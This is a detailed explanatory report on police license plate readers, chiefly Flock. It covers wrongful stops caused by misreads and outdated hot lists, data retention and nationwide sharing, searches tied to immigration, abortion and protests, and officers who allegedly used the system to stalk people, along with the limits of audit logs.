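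These counts are incomplete, because officers often recorded no outcome or recorded conflicting ones. They also don't show how many of the 161 drivers police stopped. The department's cameras read plates about 210.6 million times in those months, but that total includes reads by other companies' cameras, so it can't be used to calculate Axon's error rate per read.

Oak Park, Illinois, published figures on stops that followed Flock alerts. In a typical reporting period, police released the drivers in at least a third of these stops because of data problems, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). The town ended its Flock contract in August 2025.

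### Which errors better software can fix

CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* verified more than a dozen wrongful stops and found that machine and human errors often combined. The main kinds of failure need different remedies:

| Failure | Example | Can better software fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread character | A reader in Española, New Mexico, took a 2 for a 7, according to a lawsuit. Police handcuffed a 12-year-old passenger. | Mostly |
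| Right characters, wrong state | Police in Aurora, Colorado, matched a family's Colorado plate to a motorcycle stolen in Montana and held them at gunpoint in 2020. The city paid $1.9 million. | Mostly |
| Outdated or mistaken list entry | Brian Hofer's rental car was still listed as stolen in 2018 after police had recovered it. Officers held him and his brother at gunpoint. | Only with better record-keeping |
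| No check of the plate by eye | A San Francisco sergeant followed Denise Green's car without reading its whole plate. | No |

A stricter confidence threshold would reduce misreads, but it would also make the readers miss more wanted cars. The Aurora error was easy to spot because the family was in a minivan. Software that recognizes vehicle body types could hold back such alerts, but it can't safely reject every mismatch, because thieves put stolen plates on other vehicles. Los Angeles police, for example, recovered 24 stolen plates from vehicles that nobody had reported stolen.

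Police also get a plate's state wrong when they type it in by hand. An officer in Frisco, Texas, entered an Arkansas plate as an Arizona one, and police held an innocent family at gunpoint, according to AP's *Texas police officer holds innocent family at gunpoint after making typo*. But a plate reader checks every car that passes, many more than an officer could enter by hand in a shift.

Better cameras can't correct a bad hot list. Officers in Wisconsin stopped Amber Newell with guns drawn twice in one week in August 2026 because Milwaukee police hadn't cleared an alert linking her car to a homicide, according to Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake*. Langley wants the FBI to make NCIC entries expire and let one department challenge another's entry. Currently, a department that finds a mistake can suppress the alert only for its own officers. Expiration dates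 would help with cars recovered months ago, but a 30-day limit might not have helped Newell, whose alert was only days out of date.

Police can also find the wrong car when they search by vehicle description instead of plate. After an attempted carjacking, San Diego officers used Flock to look for a red Alfa Romeo and found a different one, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime. They arrested all three people in it, and one spent nearly a month in jail, according to the Institute for Justice.

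### Denise Green, stopped over one wrong digit

On the night of March 30, 2009, Denise Green was driving her burgundy Lexus through San Francisco when a reader on a police car misread her plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750. The photo was too blurry for the officers to check the reading. They had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the number for someone else to act on. A dispatcher confirmed that police wanted 5SOW750, which belonged to a gray GMC truck.

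Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard this and saw Green drive past. He knew the listed vehicle was a gray truck, but the first three characters of her plate matched. He followed her and stopped behind her at a red light with a clear view of the plate, but he did not read the rest of it. When backup arrived, at least four officers drew their guns. Kim handcuffed Green as she knelt, while others kept their guns pointed at her. Officers searched her and the car before Kim checked the full plate and found that it was clear. Green said the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes, while the police said it was much shorter.

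The officers with the reader had confirmed that the plate number was wanted, but nobody had compared it with Green's plate. Kim assumed the other officers had, and the department had no policy on who should do it. The trial judge found his assumption reasonable and ruled for the city without a trial.

The appeals court reversed that ruling in 2014. Judge Sessions, who wrote the opinion, noted that an unconfirmed alert does not by itself justify a stop, and the city didn't contest this. The police could have checked this alert by reading four more characters of the plate. The court held that a jury could find the stop unlawful, the force excessive and the detention an arrest without probable cause, but it didn't decide those questions itself. The city took the mismatch between the Lexus and the truck as a sign of stolen plates, while the court thought it arguably called for more investigation.

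### A family at gunpoint in Sherwood, Arkansas

A Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, flagged a family's black Chevrolet Tahoe on February 11, 2026. The stolen plate was APX55Y, and theirs was APX55X. Officer Seth Kinkade ordered the driver out at gunpoint, and a second officer did the same to the driver's partner, according to Carscoops' *Cops Draw Guns On Arkansas Family After ALPR Camera Flags Wrong Plate*. The couple's six-week-old baby was alone in the back of the car, the Institute for Justice reported. A dispatcher reported that the plate was clear only after officers had handcuffed both parents.

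According to Carscoops' *Arkansas Police Drew Guns On A Family*, the officer wrote in his report that he had checked the reader's photo and seen APX55Y, and he blamed a broken plate frame for the error. An officer who already knows what the software read may see the same characters in an unclear photo. Reading the plate on the car itself gives him a second chance to notice the mistake.

The Sherwood Police Department (2026) said that the officer had just finished training and had since received more. It knew of no earlier stop that its officers had based solely on Flock data. The department had used the cameras since January 2023, but in March 2026 it was still finalizing its written policy on them.

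### A borrowed Range Rover in Plymouth, Minnesota

On June 28, 2026, four police cars boxed in Joel Feder, a car journalist, and his wife in a store parking lot. Police had been tracking his Range Rover for days, he recounts in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates*. The car was on loan from its manufacturer and had the New Jersey plate 34 10 DTM, with the 10 in small digits. Another of the manufacturer's cars, with the plate 34 03 DTM, had lost a plate at a photo shoot in Los Angeles, and that plate had gone into the national database as 34 DTM.

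The officer checked the database before the stop, but it contained the same faulty entry. The Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the plate as lost, though it is listed as stolen in the report's summary. The summary also includes the note "Incomplete plate number in the alert."

A Flock spokesman said the software "correctly read what it was supposed to read," according to Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras*. Flock says police want alerts for partial matches because they sometimes have only part of a plate, and that it trains officers to compare the full plate (Schneier, 2026, *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*). Partial matching makes sense when a witness remembers only part of a plate number, but here it meant that one clerical error triggered alerts for several cars. If the alert had included a warning that only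 five of the seven characters matched, the officer could have known what to check.

The same entry led police in Nebraska to stop another car journalist for 90 minutes, according to Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026). The Plymouth officer told Feder that four more cars with similar plates were being tracked around Minnesota that week.

### What the list of wrongful stops counts

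The Institute for Justice, which is suing two cities over their plate readers, compiled a list of mistaken stops from media reports and court records. Its July 2026 article counts at least 27 cases since 2018, and the running list below the article has since grown to 37. About a third of the 27 began with a machine error. In the rest, officers entered wrong information or misinterpreted the data. In nearly two-thirds of the 27, officers pointed guns at innocent people before realizing the mistake.

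The list covers only fixed cameras, so it would exclude Green's stop even if it went back to 2009. Some entries weren't roadside stops. One is Roseville's 1,427 alerts, none of which led to a stop because of a misread. In others, investigators used stored reads to accuse the wrong person. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026) describes the institute's wider database, which has more than 100 incidents, including stalking by officers.

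Nobody can calculate an error rate from this list. The institute says 27 is most likely an undercount, since a driver police release after five minutes may never contact a reporter or a lawyer. A rate would also require the total number of stops that followed an alert, and the institute found only one place, Oak Park, that regularly published its alert errors. The list also doesn't show that Flock's cameras are worse than others, because Flock accounts for 29 of the 37 entries, or 78 percent, which is close to its share of the readers that volunteers have mapped.

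### How well verification works

Police and Flock both say that an alert is only a reason to check. The best evidence that checking can work comes from Roseville, where police say that none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or arrest. A dispatcher there first compares the photo with the listed plate and asks the agency that listed it whether the car is still wanted. An officer must then read the plate on the car and repeat it to the dispatcher. Done properly, these steps would have cleared Green and the Sherwood family before anyone drew a gun, and the call to the listing agency might have cleared Newell.

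Los Angeles requires less of its officers, who must "attempt to verify" an alert before a stop. That wording could allow an officer to stop a driver after trying and failing to verify the alert. Roseville's procedure would also be harder to follow in Los Angeles, where in-car cameras flagged nearly 100 different plates a day. Roseville received about two of these alerts a day, though Los Angeles also has far more officers to check them.

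## What the stored plate records reveal and which agencies can search them

Only a small number of plates trigger hot-list alerts, but the readers store a record of every car that passes. Officers can search those records weeks later, including for people nobody suspected when their cars passed.

### What the system keeps for each car

Each read includes the plate number, place, time, a picture of the plate, a wider picture of the vehicle and the camera's ID number, according to the San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury's *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026). The pictures can show people inside the car, according to EFF and ACLU of Northern California's *Verified Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (2025), filed against the city of San Jose. Flock Safety responds in *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) that its readers don't perform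 facial recognition and that officers can't use them to search for people.

A plate read doesn't include the owner's name, but an officer can get it by looking up the plate in a motor-vehicle database. The owner may not have been driving.

Flock keeps plate reads for 30 days by default, but agencies can choose a different period. San Jose paid Flock an extra $300 per camera to keep its reads for a year, then cut the period to 30 days after public criticism. San Francisco police keep plate photos longer than other Bay Area cities do and blame a 2023 city ordinance, according to *Mayor’s ‘strong’ policies leave police with Flock photos longer* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026). Copies can remain elsewhere after a read is deleted from Flock's database, because officers can download search results and agencies can forward reads to other companies' data systems, which the grand jury did not investigate.

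### What an officer can ask

The detective in the hardware-store burglary could put several kinds of question to the database:

| Question | Search | Innocent people it can return |
|---|---|---|
| Where has this van been? | Every stored read of one plate, shown as a "Vehicle Journey Map" | Someone who borrowed the van |
| Who passed the store around 2 a.m.? | Every read from chosen cameras at chosen times | Everyone else on the road |
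| Which white vans have a dented door? | A typed description or an uploaded picture | Owners of similar vans |
| Which cars travel with this one? | "Convoy analysis," which finds cars repeatedly seen near it | Neighbors, coworkers, fellow churchgoers |
| Which cars were near all three burglaries? | "Multi-geo search," which compares several places | Delivery drivers |

The Institute for Justice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from a separate lawsuit, describes city audit records that show San Jose police using description, picture, convoy and multi-geo searches. Flock also sells tools that flag repeat visitors to a place and are meant to predict a car's route.

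Multi-geo search is powerful because few cars pass several crime scenes by chance. Suppose 500,000 cars use a city's roads and 1,000 of them pass near each burglary around the time it happens. If cars moved at random, the expected number of innocent cars near all n burglaries would be:

500,000 × (1,000 / 500,000)^n

That gives an expected two matching cars for two burglaries and 0.004 for three. But people don't drive at random. A newspaper carrier who covers all three neighborhoods every night would match just as well as the burglar.

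Misread plates also make a car's history less reliable. San José's privacy office checked 358 reads and found 317 correct, or 89 percent, according to the city's *Annual Usage Report for Automated License Plate Readers* (2024). Each mistake leaves a gap in one car's history and may add a false sighting to another's, so an officer who finds no read of a car can't be sure it didn't pass the camera.

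### How local systems become one national search

A police department that uses Flock groups its cameras into a network and decides which other departments can see that network on a map. When another department requests access to the data, an administrator reviews the request or the system approves it automatically under preset rules. Once access is approved, authorized users in the requesting department can search the first department's plate reads without asking again.

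A department can share its plate reads with individual departments or with every Flock customer within a set distance, in its state or, where state law permits, in the country. If department A shares with B, and B shares with C, C can't search A's reads unless A also shares with C. Flock stores the reads centrally, so one query can cover every network the officer is allowed to search. When thousands of departments choose the nationwide setting, an officer in any of them can search for a car across the country.

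The Institute for Justice argues that Flock encourages wide sharing, because departments that limit access to their own data can see less of other departments' data. Departments still vary widely in how much they share. In San Mateo County, California, Woodside shared its plate reads with three agencies and San Bruno with 335. Some departments told the county's grand jury that broad access helped with the crimes they faced. Others thought it would not solve more crimes and could reduce local support for them.

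A small town may not realize how widely its plate reads are shared. Hundreds of agencies nationwide accessed reads from towns such as Bridgewater, Virginia, before the state banned out-of-state sharing, according to *Inside Virginia’s city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests* (Falayi, 2026). Private companies such as Home Depot and Lowe's also have Flock readers in their parking lots, and Flock encourages such customers to share their reads with police.

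### San Jose's cameras and searches

San Jose began with four Flock cameras at one intersection in 2021 and now has 474. The city and the two groups suing it have published unusually detailed figures:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | 263,771,079 | 361,494,941 |
| Reads per day | about 723,000 | about 988,000 |
| Cameras after the year's expansion | 149 | 474 |
| Reads per camera per day, at least | 4,850 | 2,080 |
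| Hot-list hits | 167,014 | 923,159 |
| Hits as a share of reads | 0.06% | 0.26% |

The per-camera figures are minimums because they divide a whole year's reads by the number of cameras the city ended up with. The city was still installing its 235th camera in April 2024 (Dodge 2026, *Why San José Leaders Embrace Flock While the Rest of the Bay*). If it averaged about 310 cameras over 2024, each camera would have made roughly 3,200 reads per day.

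In 2024, about one read in 390 matched a hot list. The share of reads that showed a wanted car was probably lower, since some hits come from misread plates or outdated lists. Hits rose more than fivefold in a year while reads rose by 37 percent, perhaps because the hot lists grew or the city changed how it counted. EFF and the ACLU also cite a much higher figure of 6.4 percent for October 2025, but that figure is hits divided by vehicles instead of reads, so a stolen car that passes 20 cameras may count as 20 hits but only one vehicle.

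The low share of hits shows that nearly all the stored reads are of cars police weren't looking for. Those reads can still be useful later. The burglar's van would not have been on a hot list when it passed the store, but the detective would want that read the next morning.

Officers searched San Jose's license-plate data nearly 2.5 million times between July 1 and December 9, 2025, according to the Institute for Justice. That is about 15,400 searches a day over 162 days, a period the complaint describes as six months. San Jose's own police ran 133,495 of the searches, according to *Data update* (2026) from HaveIBeenFlocked, an activist site that publishes audit logs. That is about 820 a day, or 5 percent of the total. Other agencies, nearly 300 of which have access, ran the rest.

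The total probably overstates outside interest in San Jose. If a Los Angeles officer searches every network she can access for one plate, San Jose's log records the search even if the car has never been there. But each such search still checks the records of San Jose drivers, and the number of searches makes meaningful review very hard.

The city's public portal listed 5,040 searches by its own police in October 2025, but at the log's average rate, a 31-day month would have about 25,500. The two figures may be based on different ways of counting searches. Only about a quarter of the logged searches had a case number, whereas the city found in its 2023 review that most entries did. The city blacked out every stated reason and plate before releasing the log.

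### How separate sightings add up

A single read shows only that a car was at one place at one time. How much a driver's whole record reveals depends largely on the number of reads:

stored sightings = trips per day × cameras passed per trip × days of retention

The Institute for Justice cites surveys in which people average two to three car trips a day. At 2.5 trips, the formula gives:

| Retention period | One camera per four trips | Two cameras per trip |
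|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 4 | 35 |
| 30 days | 19 | 150 |
| 365 days | 228 | 1,825 |

To see how many cameras San Jose drivers pass, the institute generated more than 50,000 sample routes through the city. The "vast majority" passed a camera, most of those passed at least two, and one passed 15. This suggests wide coverage, but the institute ran the test for its lawsuit and doesn't give exact percentages in the complaint.

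The city's figures suggest fewer sightings for the average car. San Jose's cameras made about 30 million reads a month in 2024 and detected 2.6 million vehicles in October 2025. If the city counted each vehicle once, that comes to roughly 12 reads per vehicle per month. The average includes cars that only passed through, so residents' cars are probably read much more often.

Records of repeated trips can reveal a driver's routine and changes to it. If a car passes the same camera heading downtown at 8:10 every weekday and returns at 5:30, an officer can infer the driver's work hours even without a camera at the driver's home or office. If the car then starts turning off toward a hospital each afternoon, the change may reveal that someone is ill. Cameras that didn't record the car can also rule out some of the routes it might have taken.

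What plate records reveal also depends on where the cameras are. San Jose has cameras on the same block as immigration lawyers' offices and around a large medical center. The city council banned cameras near places of worship and clinics that perform abortions, but police concluded that they didn't have to move any. The Institute for Justice blames narrow definitions of "near."

A long record can also protect an innocent driver. If a baker's white van is recorded near a hardware store on the night of a burglary, a month of plate reads would show that the van is there at two every morning.

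Flock objects to calling any of this tracking. It says that each read is an isolated snapshot of a vehicle and that cameras cover a small fraction of a city's roads. It contrasts this with *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 Supreme Court case in which phone records gave a man's location about 101 times a day for 127 days. Flock is right that plate records are much sparser, since even passing two cameras per trip would produce only about five sightings a day. Plate records also can't show who was driving or what the driver did after parking.

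But fewer than 101 sightings a day can be enough for an officer to learn when someone goes to work or church, and Flock's journey maps and convoy analysis are designed to join the snapshots together. The company argues that short retention keeps reads from accumulating into "long-term dossiers," which implies that the danger grows when cities keep them longer. According to the Institute for Justice, Flock announced in June 2025 that its cameras would soon stream live video and record clips. Camera density and retention are central to lawsuits in San Jose and Norfolk, Virginia, over whether police need a warrant.

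### Immigration enforcement and access from outside California

Public support for the cameras in San Jose changed "overnight," Dodge writes, after 404 Media reported in 2025 that ICE was using Flock data to track undocumented immigrants. California law limits how much its police can help with immigration enforcement and bars them from giving plate data to federal or out-of-state agencies.

Audit logs show that out-of-state agencies searched California data on a large scale anyway. They searched San Francisco's plate reads more than 1.6 million times between August 2024 and February 2025, according to Gibbs Mura's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit against Flock. Agencies from 48 other states searched the plate reads of Los Altos, a small city near San Jose, more than a million times over 2024 and 2025. These totals cover searches for every purpose, many of which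 may have concerned ordinary crimes. But some out-of-state agencies searched on ICE's behalf, according to 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System*.

Flock and its customers dispute who was responsible for outside agencies' access. Flock says that each agency controls its own sharing. Police in Mountain View, California, said that nationwide search had been "enabled without MVPD's permission or knowledge," and Los Altos police found that at least one federal agency could search their data after they had set the system to prevent it. Both sides appear to be partly right. The grand jury found that some California agencies had chosen settings that gave outsiders access. But the San Diego Police Department (2025) said that a Flock error had opened the city's plate reads to other California agencies for almost three weeks, though no federal or out-of-state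 agency got access.

Flock removed the nationwide setting for California agencies in March 2025 and blocked new out-of-state sharing in June. By August 2026, the city of El Cajon was the only California agency still sharing its network outside the state, according to the grand jury.

Outside agencies can still get results by asking a California officer to run the search, which the grand jury calls "side-sharing." Government Technology reported on 20 searches of San Jose's data that other California police apparently ran for federal authorities. The Institute for Justice counts more than a dozen others whose entries mention ICE, Customs and Border Protection or Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), an investigative branch of ICE. An entry naming HSI doesn't prove an immigration purpose, since HSI also investigates other crimes.

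The few dozen searches, out of several million, are only those in which an officer typed the federal connection into the log. The log records which agency ran a search but not who received the results. In the 2025 log that the grand jury analyzed, other California agencies gave only "Investigation" as the reason for 13.1 percent of their searches. Even "warrant" is ambiguous, because it could mean a judge's warrant or an administrative one from ICE. Since December 2025, Flock has required officers to choose an offense from a list, which makes searches easier to sort, but an officer can still choose a false one.

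Federal agencies also had direct access for a time. Flock denied having federal contracts, then admitted to a pilot program with CBP and HSI, according to the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025). The company paused the program in August 2025. Michael Soyfer, an attorney at the institute, argued that the pause would do little because federal agents could still use local police logins or ask local police to run searches.

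### The Texas search for a woman who had an abortion

In May 2025, a sheriff's officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the country for a woman. He wrote in the log that she had had an abortion, 404 Media reported. The search reached cameras in states where abortion is legal.

The sheriff said the woman's family feared for her safety and that his office was trying to help her, not charge her with a crime. Flock also defended the search as an effort to find a missing person. 404 Media later reported that court records showed police had considered charging her. The officers may have had both aims, but the records contradict the claim that the search was only a welfare check.

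The log entry shows that one officer could search plate records from much of the country for a reason that police in some of those places could not lawfully have acted on themselves. It doesn't establish what the officers intended. The case became public because he wrote "abortion", whereas an entry such as "missing person" would probably have attracted no attention.

### Searches related to protests

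More than 50 federal, state and local agencies, including Border Patrol, ran hundreds of searches connected with protests between December 2024 and October 2025, according to 404 Media's *Cops Used Flock to Monitor No Kings Protests Around the Country*, which reported on logs that EFF obtained. Many of the searches concerned the "No Kings" demonstrations against the Trump administration, and some focused on particular activist groups, The Record reported.

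These searches made up fewer than one in 12,000 of the 12 million searches in EFF's logs. As with immigration searches, the count includes only those whose stated reason revealed the connection. Even a few searches can also affect many people, because one search of the cameras around a rally could return the plates of everyone who drove there.

The purpose of a protest search is often unclear. An officer who gives "protest" as the reason for a search may be looking for a driver who hit a marcher, or may want to know who attended. San Jose's policy forbids using the cameras to monitor activity protected by the First Amendment, but the public can't check whether officers comply because the city chose to black out the reasons.

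In 2012 the Associated Press reported that New York police had used plate readers to list drivers who attended prayers at mosques, according to EFF and the ACLU. In September 2026, 404 Media reported that a Flock webinar taught police how to watch No Kings protests. The dashboard in the webinar combined a protest response plan with building floor plans and live video, so concern about police monitoring extends beyond stored plate records.

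### Exposed cameras and borrowed logins

Falayi reported that when a Virginia police chief asked Flock how it shared his department's data, a company vice president sent him a script stating that nobody had successfully hacked Flock's platform or cloud system. This didn't directly answer his question. Outsiders can get access without hacking the central system if the company leaves a device open or an officer shares a password.

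In December 2025, 404 Media reported that anyone could view at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras online without a password. Condors are video cameras that can follow people, not plate readers. Flock called the problem a limited configuration error and said it had fixed it. According to the Institute for Justice, the company had also accidentally exposed an internal dashboard, which showed that it was sending customers' images to gig workers in the Philippines to label for AI training. Flock's guide for those workers included photos of cars with California plates.

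Using someone else's login is a more direct way to reach the plate records. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the Federal Trade Commission in November 2025 that thieves had stolen passwords for at least 35 Flock customer accounts. Flock answered that 97 percent of its police customers had turned on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. That makes a stolen password much less useful, but it may not stop an officer who willingly helps someone else log in. 404 Media reported that a federal drug agent used an Illinois officer's login to run immigration searches, which appeared in the log under the officer's name.

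Wrong settings can expose plate records to unauthorized users, as a stolen password can. In Redwood City, California, wrong settings let unauthorized agencies and Flock employees search the city's plate reads at least 99 times in two years, according to *Redwood City Police admit to improper street camera data sharing* (de Moraes, 2026). Flock has since restricted accounts for users outside an agency, and in April 2026 it introduced a tool that flags unusual search patterns, though someone at the agency still has to investigate them. Several San Mateo County departments didn't give the grand jury the audit reports it requested, but the grand jury cautioned that the reports might exist.

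## Officers who searched plate records for private reasons

The detective investigating the hardware-store burglary can log in and search for the white van by its plate number. She could search for her ex-husband's car the same way. The system prompts her for a reason, but she can enter "burglary investigation" and see the results at once. Usually no supervisor or judge has to approve the search first, the software can't verify the reason, and her ex-husband isn't notified.

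Some officers keep this access even when they have no police work to do. The Institute for Justice's database of plate-reader abuse, which Ingraham runs, lists an officer in Akron, Ohio, who could still search while on leave after fatally shooting a 15-year-old boy. Other officers have allegedly run searches as favors. San Jose police fired an officer who allegedly tracked a domestic violence victim for her abuser. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police arrested an officer who allegedly looked up an undercover investigator's vehicle for a drug suspect.

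### What the audit log can and can't show

The log records the user account, time, plate and stated reason for each search. These records can show how often one account searched for one car, but not whether the reason was true, who was using the account or what that person did with the results. An Indianapolis officer faces charges that he tracked his ex-wife more than 1,000 times with a colleague's login. If he did, the log would attribute those searches to the colleague.

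Even an accurate log entry may not show why an officer ran a search. DeFlock The USA's *Seven Searches in Milton* (2026) reports that a Milton detective lost his job after searching for his wife's plate seven times, and that his lawyer says it was a medical emergency. The log would contain the same seven entries whether he was worried about her or spying on her. Investigators need other evidence, such as phone calls and messages, to determine the motive.

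Many officers barely give a reason for their searches. In its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice found that "cj," "stolen" and "inv" were the reasons entered for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly entered "la la la la." Officers elsewhere entered "LMAO" and "idk," according to TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026). A reviewer would notice these entries much more easily than a plausible lie such as "drug investigation."

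Privacy advocates want Flock to require a criminal case number for every search, according to Slashdot's *Rogue Police Officers Have Turned Flock's Nationwide Camera Network*, which excerpts a Washington Post investigation. A reviewer could then check whether the plate is connected to the case. The rule would help only if someone did check, because an officer could enter the number of a real but unrelated case.

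### Three officers

Asad Zahir, a patrol officer in Shively, Kentucky, allegedly ran 2,048 searches, about 16 a day, between January and May 2026 for two vehicles belonging to his ex-girlfriend, the mother of his child. Court records say he also harassed and threatened her, and she sought an order of protection. Police say he made 241 of the searches while the order was in force, from April 17 to May 6. He gave a drug investigation as the reason, although she was not the subject of one, according to KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system*.

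Flock's new auditing software flagged the searches on August 24, more than three months after the last of them. Police had Zahir in custody the next day. He faces five counts of official misconduct and five of unlawful access to a computer. The accusations remain unproven, and a judge has entered a not guilty plea for him, according to WDRB's *Judge enters not guilty plea for Shively police officer*.

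Zachary Klein, an 11-year veteran of the police department in Lufkin, Texas, pleaded guilty to 100 felony counts of misuse of official information, and on September 30, 2026, a court sentenced him to five years in prison. State investigators found that for two years he had used Flock and other police databases to track his ex-girlfriend, her relatives and men she had dated. His misconduct also jeopardized an open manslaughter case, the district attorney told USA TODAY, whose report appears in Money Talks News' *One of Nation’s Most Prolific Flockers Sent to Prison for Misuse* (2026).

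The report puts Klein's unauthorized searches at 25,000. Ingraham's entry, written while Klein was awaiting trial, gives more than 10,000 searches for the ex-girlfriend and people she knew. USA TODAY's own investigation had found that he monitored individual cars thousands of times. The newspaper counts him among at least 27 police and sheriff's employees who have been arrested, dismissed, put on leave or investigated as a result of its reporting. He was the first of them to be convicted.

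The third officer, Elizabeth Snowman of Mooresville, North Carolina, allegedly made far fewer searches. While auditing its Flock system, her department found 31 searches she had allegedly made to track her boyfriend's ex-wife, at least two of them while off duty. Her chief said she had listed most of them as motor vehicle infractions. Police arrested her on August 5, 2026, on a charge of accessing computers. ABC News' *Officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras to track boyfriend's ex-wife* (2026) gives no period for the searches and reports no conviction. The department was also reviewing 10 other possible cases of misuse, and the chief considered three of them potentially "problematic".

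### What the Institute for Justice has counted

The institute compiles its database from media reports and public records. It had more than 140 entries when it opened on August 12, 2026, and has since grown to 279:

| Category | Entries | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-law-enforcement use | 131 | Personal misuse, or misuse that the agency didn't explain |
| Stalking | 82 | Tracking a current, former or hoped-for partner, a romantic rival or a relative |
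| Error | 36 | Misread plates and misinterpreted data, including wrongful stops |
| Other misuse | 28 | Policy violations, unauthorized sharing and other abuses |
| No category given | 2 | |

The incidents in the total vary widely in size. One entry covers all 1.6 million out-of-state searches of San Francisco's data, while three Little Rock officers suspended together get an entry each. Some cases had no obvious victim. A Georgia deputy, for example, searched for himself. As with the wrongful stops, the institute counts only incidents involving fixed cameras, and its lawsuits give it an interest in showing that abuse is common. The individual entries are still useful because most describe a particular person, place and alleged act.

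A separate list, the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, covers only stalking that involves romantic partners or rivals. It had at least 47 cases in late August 2026 and now has about 90. Most are still allegations. Five entries record a conviction or a plea of guilty or no contest, and Klein's conviction makes six. In one of the five, a jury convicted Alexander Vanny, a former California deputy, on 10 charges, including stalking and unauthorized access to electronic data. He received six years in prison, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). His lawyer said he had acted out of concern for his former fiancée.

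The institute writes that nearly all the officers on the list faced charges and lost their jobs, but that description no longer fits the entries well. A Texas lieutenant received a two-day suspension. Idaho's attorney general concluded that a sheriff who searched for his wife's vehicle hundreds of times had committed no crime. In Pasadena, Texas, an officer avoided prosecution by giving up his police license, according to ABC13 Houston's *Former Pasadena officer avoids prosecution by surrendering license* (2026). Such cases end without a verdict, and the public may never hear of them.

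### How misuse comes to light

According to the institute, most of the stalking cases came to light because victims went to the police, and departments' internal investigations first uncovered only a few. Tom's Hardware also reported that the person being stalked usually exposed the officer.

Some victims found the evidence themselves. In Milwaukee, two people looked up their plates on HaveIBeenFlocked, a site that publishes audit logs, and learned that an officer had allegedly searched for them nearly 180 times in two months. A woman in Massachusetts who said she had changed her identity to escape an abusive officer learned from the same site that he was tracking her. They could do this only because some agencies had released logs with the plate numbers visible.

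Audits and reporters now uncover more cases. Most entries on the stalking list don't include how the case surfaced, but among those that do, victims, audits and reporters each account for about half a dozen. Reporters often found the misuse by looking for unusual patterns in search logs. In Eastpointe, Michigan, USA TODAY's reporters were the first to notice that an officer had searched for one plate more than 600 times in 10 months, though his department could have run the same check on its own records.

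Allegations in Georgia mounted after Flock introduced its audit tool (Croft, 2026, *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool*). Some of the misuse dated back months or years, so at least part of the increase comes from better detection. Georgia accounted for 57 of the 170 incidents in the database in late August, although only about 3 percent of Americans live there (Jarrett, 2026, *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*). Georgia's officers may misuse the system more than officers elsewhere, but its agencies may also be looking harder for misuse. The database names seven employees of the Hall County sheriff's office alone.

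Flock responds to reports of abuse by pointing out that its system has 140,000 monthly users. The database's 213 entries for stalking and non-law-enforcement use come to about one for every 660 users, but this ratio compares several years of known cases with one month's users and leaves out officers who haven't been caught. An officer is likely to go uncaught if the victim suspects nothing, the department doesn't audit its searches and no outsider can see the log. No one has a reliable estimate of how many such officers there are.

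### How well audits can work

The simplest audit is to read a random sample of searches. If a share p of all searches is improper and the auditor recognizes an improper search with probability q, then for a sample of n searches:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p × q)^n

An audit in Savannah, Georgia, found 127 inappropriate searches among roughly 39,000, or about one in 307, according to Atlanta Black Star (2026). With that rate, the formula gives:

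| Searches sampled | If the auditor recognizes every improper search | If the auditor recognizes one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28% | 3% |
| 500 | 80% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 28% |

The right-hand column is probably closer to real audits when officers enter plausible reasons. Savannah's true rate may also have been higher. Ingraham's database lists two officers there who allegedly made about 400 searches each, far more than the audit's total of 127, so the audit may have covered a shorter period or missed many of the searches.

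Reviewing every search takes a lot of staff time. At two minutes each, Savannah's 39,000 searches would take 1,300 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. The reviewers may also be misusing the system themselves. The database includes several police chiefs, one of whom resigned after tracking his ex-girlfriend and her new boyfriend more than 200 times. In Milwaukee, the department assigned a detective to investigate a colleague's misuse of Flock, and the detective was later accused of misusing it too.

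Counting how often each officer searches for each plate is a much more efficient way to detect misuse. Zahir's alleged 2,048 searches for two vehicles would stand out, whatever reason he typed. Flock now requires its customers to use its software that flags unusual searches.

Counting searches works best against officers who look up the same plate obsessively. A cutoff of 50 searches for one plate would miss Snowman, who allegedly ran 31. A lower cutoff would catch more misuse but would also flag detectives legitimately following a suspect. An officer who needs to find a person only once may never trigger a flag. In Mansfield, Ohio, a 911 dispatcher resigned after using the cameras to track down a woman and ask for her phone number.

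Departments also have to act on the misuse they find. The Washington Post investigation reported that some let officers keep using the system after warnings that they were misusing it. News From The States reported that at least five officers in Racine County, Wisconsin, had come under investigation for Flock misuse by July 2026, but that none faced criminal charges.

### Flock's defense of the log

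Flock argues that its technology helps expose misuse. "Any misuse is unacceptable and responsible technology should help bring it to light," the company told ABC News. The argument has some force because every search an officer makes for an ex-girlfriend's car leaves a dated entry, whereas driving past her house may leave no record. Prosecutors in Kentucky alleged 241 searches during a protection order, a count they could hardly have made without the log.

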